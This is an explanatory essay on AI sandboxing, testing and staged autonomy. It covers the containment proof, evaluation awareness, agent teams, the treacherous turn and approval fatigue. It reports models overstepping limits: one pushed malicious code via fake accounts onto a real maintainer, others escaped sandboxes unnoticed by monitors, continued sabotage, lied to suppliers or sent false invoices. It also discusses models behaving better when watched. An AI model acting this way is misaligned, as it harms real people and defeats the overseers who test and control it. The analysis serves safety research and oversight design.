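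AI companies did not wait for this debate to be settled. OpenAI's dots, for example, can work in their owners' apps, so they are not boxed. Current agents are also much less capable than the systems Vinge had in mind, and in trials so far many have failed to get past a login page. The boxing debate is therefore a better guide to how far owners can rely on sandboxes in future than to how useful sandboxes are today.

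### Can a program check whether another program is harmful?

An owner could try to avoid these difficulties by checking an AI system before running it, but no procedure can do this correctly for every possible program, as *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) proves.

They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that correctly decides, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D would harm people.

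The proof uses the halting problem. Some programs finish, while others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide which will happen for every program and input. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and never makes a mistake.
2. Take any program T and input I. T only performs calculations in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
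4. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes and does not harm them if T runs forever. By checking HaltHarm, the Harm procedure would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to show how hard it can be to predict even tiny programs. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of its size. The record holder among programs with five working states, found in 1989, wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 nobody knew whether another program of that size could beat it, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of the candidates. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers proved that none could. People can therefore settle particular questions of this kind, even though no general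 method can settle them all.

The theorem correctly rules out a checker that both blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. It does not show that sandboxes cannot work, because an owner can accept a checker that also blocks some harmless actions. For example, a $50 payment limit will sometimes stop a sensible $60 purchase, which wastes a little of the owner's time. An owner can also switch a program off after an hour without working out whether it would ever have finished.

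Lampson had made a related point 43 years earlier. He wrote that confinement is a constraint people can impose on a program while it runs, rather than a property of the program itself. People who confine a program do not need to predict everything it might try if the barriers around it are strong enough.

Owners can go further and build a system within limits they can check. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a particular property. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that it works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but doubt that it could contain a superintelligent machine, which could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. They argue that the machine would need this freedom to help with epidemics or climate change.

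Their objection is strong against attempts to prove that an advanced AI is harmless, but weaker against attempts to prove that a simple barrier works. The program that rejects payments above $50 can be a few lines long, however complicated the agent that requests them. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system core that can isolate programs from each other, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, but it covers far more than ordinary testing could.

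A proof also covers only what someone has defined precisely. "Never pay more than $50" is easy to define and can be enforced by a short program, but nobody has a comparable definition of "never mislead a customer". The shop's owner therefore still has to read the agent's emails, limit it to approved replies, or trust it to be honest.

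## Does good behaviour in a sandbox predict good behaviour outside it?

Good behaviour in a sandbox is evidence that an agent will behave well outside it, but weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a long clean record may still fail in rare cases, and real use may bring situations that the tests never included. The agent may also realise it is being tested and behave differently.

### How much a clean record proves

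If an agent has an independent chance p of failing each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the accumulating errors discussed earlier. If it passes all n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

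After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. An agent that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses, but would have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. To lower the bound to one in a million, the owner would need three million clean runs.

Tests of long-running agents are much smaller than this because each run is expensive. Vending-Bench scores come from five or six runs per model, and a thousand runs of GPT-6 Astra at $810 each would cost $810,000. Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, but six honest runs are compatible with a model that lies in up to 39% of runs. (The 3/n shortcut would give 50%, as it is accurate only when n is large.)

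The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose that on 1% of days the real shop faces something the sandbox never included, such as a supplier offering a secret payment, and the agent behaves badly on half of those days. It would then misbehave on 0.5% of all days, which is above the bound, and a million more runs in the same sandbox would not reveal the problem.

### Tests that models recognise

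Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. The UK's AISI discussed it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

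A model's suspicion that it is being tested would not matter if the model behaved the same way regardless, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. But Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2 voices such suspicion more often than other recent Claude models and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

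The 96% figure counts how often the model considered the possibility, not how often this changed what it did. Anthropic comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour with readings of the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

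Experiments suggest that AI models usually behave better when they think they are being tested. Anthropic suppressed a pattern in one model's internal activity that represented being in a test. Misaligned behaviour then increased moderately, to a rate above that of Claude Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5, according to the result quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*. Random changes to the model's activity had much smaller effects, so the disturbance alone probably did not cause the increase. However, suppressing other patterns linked to test awareness also had little effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. In a blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it stated that the situation was real.

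Test awareness can also hide what a model can do. Claude Fable 5.2 treated Vending-Bench as an exam and ordered too little stock. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but with stronger safeguards.

A model can make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. This happened in July 2026 in the AISI security test with internet access, where Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world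 harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As they added more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Even when the notes included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently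 carried out attacks that they had described as harmful when asked directly.

An owner therefore can't learn much by asking an agent what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model correctly identifies its environment as simulated, because it may also mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

### Opportunities the sandbox did not contain

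After six months of real trading, the shop's agent might have credit with suppliers, customers who trust it and a password that somebody sent it by mistake. Testers can simulate such things only if they think of them. For example, OpenAI's model for long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

Where a test begins can also change the result. UK AISI looked for models that would sabotage AI safety research and found none that did so unprompted. It also ran "continuation" tests to see whether models would carry on with sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Tests that always started the models on a fresh task would have missed this. An agent that inherits another model's notes also starts partway through a task.

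### Agents in groups

An owner might test one agent and then deploy a team of nine. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and tested each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first target. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money, and their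 safety score was the share of cases the program caught.

In the other programming task, the agents built a news recommender. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to choose between accuracy and views. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent's: sepsis | News recommender |
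|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so an owner could not have used the model's general ability or its result on a different task to predict how a team would behave.

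Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix problems they found outside their own part of the work. In the sepsis task, 84% of the single agents' advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

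Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. All the models were Claude models, and both programming tasks forced a conflict between safety and business, so we can't tell from the results how often teams would cause harm in ordinary work.

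Agents that work for different people have other difficulties. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. It compared one agent that served everybody with a team with one agent per user.

When the users shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers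 did not check its judgements against human ones.

Some of these failures had simple causes. In the group orders and bookings, an agent often paid before it had read a message about what one of the users wanted. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed runs with payment blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. Most of the study concerns poor coordination rather than deliberate misconduct, but testing one agent alone would have missed both.

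Even an exact record of how individual agents behave may not be enough to predict what a group will do. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents shared two services, and a group could finish all eight jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. The researchers gave every agent in a group the same random number or gave each agent a different one. Sol and Gemini agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way, but their groups wasted less capacity when the numbers differed. Copies of one model that receive the same input may all make the same choice, even when the group would do better if they split up.

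### The treacherous turn

All of these differences can arise without the agent planning anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a case in which the agent does plan, which he called the treacherous turn. A misaligned AI system might understand that its developers would retrain it or switch it off if it behaved badly. If it cared about the long term, it would have a reason to cooperate while weak and pursue its own aims only once nobody could stop it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deceiving people and recognising tests could appear harmless until its release.

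Passing more tests does little to rule out an agent that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent is well behaved, a 9% chance that it misbehaves openly in one test out of ten, and a 1% chance that it is waiting. An openly misbehaving agent would pass 100 tests in a row only 0.003% of the time, so 100 clean tests practically rule it out. But a waiting agent passes every test, just as a well-behaved one does, so the chance that the agent is waiting rises from 1% to 1.1%.

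To carry out a treacherous turn, a system would need aims that outlast its current task, an understanding of how people would react, and enough self-control to avoid giving itself away. It would be strong evidence of such a plan if a model behaved well whenever people could stop it and badly whenever it expected to succeed, especially if its reasoning or internal activity showed that it was waiting. It would be evidence against such a plan if the model behaved equally well after researchers had convinced it that it was free to act, or if its misconduct had nothing to do with its chances of success.

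Current models have some of these abilities. They can often recognise a test, and several have behaved better when they did. But most of their known misconduct doesn't resemble patient waiting. Agents have lied to simulated suppliers for a few cents per soda and broken into a real company to get a better test score. Mythos 5 attacked people whom it described as part of a test, whereas a treacherous system would behave well when it thought it was being tested.

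A simpler explanation for most of this evidence is that training taught the models to behave well in certain kinds of situation, and this behaviour carried over imperfectly to others. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something similar for Mythos 5, whose training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. A model like this could still do serious harm outside a sandbox, but it would probably keep making mistakes that people could notice.

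A system would probably also try to deceive people before it was good at it, which would give its developers some warning. That is less reassuring if abilities can improve a great deal from one model to the next. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models covered have severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. It also lists two limitations: evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

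### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic's sandbox tests show that a model's behaviour can improve a lot, but the improvement is hard to interpret. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and measured how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes this as a result from controlled tests.

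A more than twelvefold drop is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, at least in tests of this kind. But 3.1% is still high for an agent that runs continuously. If the shop's agent came across a similar gap once a day and had a 3.1% chance of using it each time, it would have about a 61% chance (1 − 0.969³⁰) of doing so at least once in 30 days.

The rate could also be higher when the model does not suspect a test. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's scenarios, as it did in AISI's test, and never left the sandbox in those. All of its misconduct would then have occurred in the other 4%, a rate of about 78% in the scenarios it took to be real (3.1 ÷ 4). This is an extreme assumption, and if suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% in both groups. The published figure alone is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

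When researchers recreated the July incident, newer models did better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues think test awareness may explain part of Opus 5.5's better behaviour.

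A model can become less likely to leave a sandbox without becoming less able to. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. With its safeguards off, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 adds that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Mythos 5.2 seems less willing to leave a sandbox than Mythos 5 was, but better at it than earlier models when it tries. If it were more willing outside the test, its owner could not count on it to fail.

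### Getting better evidence

Testers can make their simulations harder to recognise. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings where people actually use models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and also checked whether the models could tell tests from real use.

This method needs more realistic simulations as models get better at recognising them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. But more realism can put people at risk, as happened in AISI's test when Mythos 5 used its internet access to reach a real programmer. Nobody can responsibly test whether an agent would seize control of a company by giving it a real chance to do so.

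Researchers can also study what agents have already done in real use, either by searching old records for misconduct or by giving a new model the first half of a real job and seeing how it continues. The situations are realistic because they happened, and there are many of them. A million independent jobs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about three in a million.

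But those records come from agents with permissions people had already given them. If the shop's agent could never spend more than $50, its records contain no evidence of what it would do with $10,000. A search can also miss misconduct that the agent has explained away. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor for past activity would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

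Researchers can also read a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. This matters more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that a Mythos model acted as though it recognised a test, but its written reasoning contained no sign of this.

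Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did in an experiment, is the most direct way to find out whether the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. But researchers can suppress only the patterns of test awareness they have found, and ivanov argues that Anthropic strongly underestimates how well models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppression also changes the model, so the results may not apply exactly to the version people use.

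It also requires access to the model's inner workings, which the online shop's owner does not have. Apollo Research argues that outside testers need this access too, and that without it they may soon be unable to verify developers' claims about the risk of losing control of a model.

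## How would autonomy be widened in stages?

No test fully predicts how an agent will behave in real use, so an owner can treat the first months of real use as part of the test. In staged autonomy, the owner gives the agent one small permission, watches what it does with it, and adds another only if the results are good. The hard parts are deciding what counts as a good result and making sure the owner can still take the permission back.

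### One permission at a time

The owner first chooses what to widen. The owner could give an agent more time between reviews, more money, or more say in choosing its tasks, or could let it contact more people, run more copies of itself, or take some irreversible actions. Money is usually a good place to start, because a bank can enforce the limit and the owner can measure any loss. Permission for irreversible actions should come late, if at all.

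Before granting each permission, the owner writes down what evidence would justify the next one, including a numerical threshold and a date. Setting the standard in advance matters because, after three months without trouble, almost any record can look good enough. The evidence should come from records the agent can't edit, such as bank statements, because the agent might report only its best week, much as the models in Epoch AI's experiment played down their repeated training runs.

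The owner then widens only that one thing. Suppose the owner raised the budget and let the agent email suppliers in the same month, and profit fell by $600. The agent might have bought useless advertisements or agreed to pay too much for wax, and the owner would have to investigate both. The agent can also combine a new permission with old ones, so the owner has to watch everything it does, even work that seems unrelated to the change.

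The size of each step matters too. Good behaviour with a $50 limit is fair evidence of how the agent will behave with $100, because it will face much the same choices, but weak evidence of how it will behave with $10,000, which could pay for a lawyer or a year's rent on a storeroom. Getting from $50 to $10,000 by doubling the limit each time would take eight steps, which is slow, but the agent would never control more than twice what it had already handled well.

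Before granting a permission, the owner should also decide what results would lead them to revoke it, and make sure they can do so without the agent's help. A bank can cancel a payment card in minutes, but email access is harder to take away because customers will keep writing to the address and expecting answers.

### A five-stage plan for the online shop

Suppose the shop sells 500 candles a month at $20 each and makes $4,000 in profit, as in the earlier example. The owner might widen the agent's autonomy like this:

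| Stage | New permission | Evidence needed to go on | Withdrawal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts plans and emails, while the owner sends and buys everything | Over 4 weeks, the owner uses at least 95 of 100 drafts unchanged | One false claim about safety restarts the 4 weeks |
| 2 | Spends up to $50 a week on advertisements at one approved site | Over 8 weeks, the advertisements sell at least 50 extra candles | The owner cancels the card if the agent buys anything else or tries to get another card |
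| 3 | Answers up to 10 customer emails a day without approval | Over 12 weeks, no false claims in 840 emails and at most 4 complaints | One false safety claim, or 2 complaints in a week, returns the agent to drafting |
| 4 | Chooses its own tasks each week, within the same limits | Over 12 weeks, the owner would have approved 9 in 10 of its choices, and profit averages at least $4,000 a month | The owner takes back the task list after 2 forbidden choices in a month, or a month's profit below $3,600 |
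| 5 | Has a card whose balance doubles each month, from $50 up to $10,000 | Each balance earns back what it cost before the next doubling | Losing more than a fifth of a balance cuts the limit to a quarter |

Some of these figures are simple arithmetic. A candle costs the shop $12, so each sale makes $8 in profit, and $400 of advertising has to sell 50 extra candles to pay for itself. Reading 840 emails at 30 seconds each would take the owner seven hours, or about 35 minutes a week. Other figures are judgements, and an owner with less to lose could move faster.

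The fourth stage adds no money or contacts, but it is the biggest change because the agent starts to decide what is worth doing. The owner should judge each choice before seeing how it turned out, since a lucky profit can make a bad decision look good. The agent might also try to produce evidence of success instead of succeeding, as Saul did with its paid testers, so the owner should not count candles that the agent paid somebody to buy.

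Even if none of the 840 emails contains a false claim, the true rate of false claims could still be as high as 0.36% by the 3/n rule from the last section, or about 13 over the next year. The owner should therefore keep reading a sample of the emails after the third stage ends.

If nothing went wrong, the agent would have the full $10,000 after about 16 months. It would still have to ask before borrowing money, deleting records, signing a long contract or starting copies of itself. The plan therefore does not give the agent complete open-ended autonomy, and the owner may never have a good reason to go further.

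### Levels of autonomy

Most published schemes describe the levels an agent might reach and pay less attention to what should move it from one to the next. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. Applied to the shop's next advertisement, they would work roughly like this:

| Level | The user's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
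| 1 | Operator | The owner plans and writes the advertisement, and the agent suggests wording |
| 2 | Collaborator | The owner and the agent divide the work, and the owner can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks the owner about customers and taste |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything, but asks for a missing password or for agreement to a payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the owner can only read its log or switch it off |

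Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and from what its tools allow it to do. A very capable agent may still have to ask before every action, and an agent with only a calculator could work unsupervised for years without being able to do much harm.

This makes the levels clear, but a level alone is a poor measure of danger. In the shop's fifth stage, the agent is at the same level whether it has $100 or $10,000. Feng and colleagues point out a similar problem in AI companies' safety rules. A company might consider an agent that earns money by itself more dangerous than one that needs a user's approval to do so, but the two carry similar risks if the user only has to click "approve".

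They think the risks of the highest level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as work so complex that a person's involvement would make it worse, or an agent in a sandbox that keeps its actions from affecting the outside world. At this level, an owner who notices a small problem, such as an ugly advertisement, has to either put up with it or shut everything down.

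Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by first letting it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a pass mark, a helper offers approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least help it needs determines its level. This is a sensible way to find out whether an agent needs a person to finish its work, but it doesn't test whether other people need protection from the agent. An agent can cause harm without help, as Qwen 3.8 did when it sent strangers $12,431 in false invoices.

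They also propose an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to show that the agent stays at or below that level. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, tools and environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. This rule would also be useful for the shop, because an agent's good behaviour with an email account doesn't show how it would use a database.

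Other schemes use similar words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, compares the five levels with a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, a "consultant" is an AI that does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the word for the person, with the agent already in charge of the work, so a company that advertises a "consultant-level" agent could mean either.

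*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, and to the levels that engineers use for driverless cars.

### What users can let a dot do

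OpenAI leaves much of the staging to the users of its dots. A user gives a dot goals and defines what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Keverenge reports that users can write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it, and that users must always do some sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI offers settings that include "Always ask", which requires approval even to read information, and "Allow read actions", which allows reading without approval. A cautious user could start with "Always ask" and switch one app to "Allow read actions" after a month without problems.

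Amanda Caswell, in Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, would let an AI assistant find a better deal on an internet bill but not sign up with the new provider. This is a good point for most people to require approval because, unlike searching, signing up may commit them to a two-year contract.

A separate check also takes place before a dot acts, because agents are sometimes wrong about what they may do. One of OpenAI's models, for example, decided that the money in somebody's wallet was "effectively abandoned". The check is less useful if the checker would accept the same excuse. For its internal persistent agents, OpenAI combines automatic review with a sandbox, identities for the agents and tools for observing what they do.

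When OpenAI launched dots, companies on its Enterprise plan had them only if an administrator switched them on. Since 18 November 2026, dots have been available to these companies unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Each member can still create only one personal dot, which limits the number of copies.

On 2 December, dots gained a more important permission, which lets them sign in to websites with a saved login after the user approves it (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). With the password manager 1Password, the AI model never sees the password. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, so one approval may cover hundreds of later actions. OpenAI also warns that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't eliminate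 it.

On the same day, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its $20 plan, so it widened both who could have a dot and what a dot could do. If complaints rose in December, it would be harder to tell whether new users or saved logins were responsible. OpenAI could partly work this out by looking only at customers who already had dots, but making one change at a time would have given a clearer answer.

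### More time without more permissions

Persistent mode, an unreleased Codex feature, would give an agent more time and more say in choosing its tasks, but no new permissions. This is a sensible way to stage autonomy. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* suggests using the mode for jobs with a minute of work followed by ten minutes of waiting, such as checking whether new software has passed its tests. The agent would have little to decide, and the user would not have to remember to check. The piece advises against using it for open-ended work such as writing a proposal, where the next step depends on what people think of the last one.

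But more running time makes the existing permissions matter more, because an agent that wakes every three minutes has 480 chances a day to do whatever it can do without asking. The owner might also prefer to test the agent's choice of tasks separately. LoopX, an open-source project, and Google's Gemini Managed Agents make this easier because ordinary code sets when the model wakes and which job it gets. An owner could run an agent this way for a few months and then let it choose its own tasks.

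### How people widen autonomy in practice

People usually give an agent more freedom as they get used to it, and few follow a written plan. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how this happens across millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code. It measured each "turn", the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

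The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably don't fully explain it. People may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

The clearest changes came with experience:

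| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could act without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

In the first row, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but let it work and step in when it needs redirecting. Beginners approve each action, so they have less need to interrupt.

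This is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions make it less reassuring. In 32% of cases, users stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. The results are good evidence that people steer their agents, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a rare, harmful action in time. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

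Claude Code did some of the supervising itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic argues that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and few owners would leave an agent alone with a job it fails half the time. The estimate is also based on how long a person would need, and a model may finish the same job much faster, so Anthropic cautions against comparing it directly with the time a model spends working.

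The February figures are fairly old, and they come from coding sessions with a person present, not from always-on agents like dots. In a later Anthropic report covering about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. At one approval request every two minutes, that would be 600 a week.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive that many requests may stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* reports Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the requests may be reasonable, but it doesn't rule it out either. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A careful user might refuse those 10 and 60 others. A user who refused 70 at random would have the same approval rate but would stop,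 on average, fewer than one harmful request.

An owner could tell the two apart by occasionally adding a fake request that nobody should approve, such as a payment to an unknown account. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether staff notice them. If the owner approved the fake payment, the approval gate would not be protecting the shop, and the clean record from that stage would be much weaker evidence.

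Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade a distracted user to approve riskier actions until it had much more freedom than the user meant to give it. This could also happen by accident if training rewarded an agent for wording its requests in ways that made people more likely to approve them.

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes. When one took over the approvals, it missed 17% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. That is worse than a careful person might do but much better than approving everything. The reviewer could handle routine requests and leave a few important ones to the owner.

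In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If the same share applied to the shop's agent and it took 720 actions a day, the owner would have about six to approve, which would take three minutes at 30 seconds each. But nearly half of the actions in the sample came from software work, and an agent that writes to customers all day would take many more irreversible ones. The owner can make some of these reversible, for example by holding each email for an hour before it goes out.

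Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules. Still, over 40% of experienced users' sessions ran without manual approval, so if every action required approval, people would probably approve many of them without reading them. They could more easily take a rule seriously if it covered only large payments, new contracts and deletions.

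### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars have a much longer record of staged autonomy than AI agents do. Waymo first tested its cars with a person ready to take the wheel. In 2020 it opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Its employees began taking driverless freeway rides there in 2024. Paying passengers could take them in three metropolitan areas from November 2025, after the cars had gained years of experience on slower streets.

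The results have been very good on average. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own, but even a much smaller reduction would be impressive over that distance.

The same month, on 11 November, California withdrew Waymo's permission to run driverless cars on freeways after several of them had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still driving on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which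 had no fix yet.

This is how a withdrawal rule should work, even though it looks like a failure. Waymo said that no collision or injury had resulted, so California acted on a near miss. Because freeways were a separate permission, the company could give them up without stopping everything else. Waymo's cars stayed at the same level on the scale that engineers use for driverless cars, because they still drove themselves, but they did so in fewer places. This is another reason not to judge an agent's freedom by its level alone.

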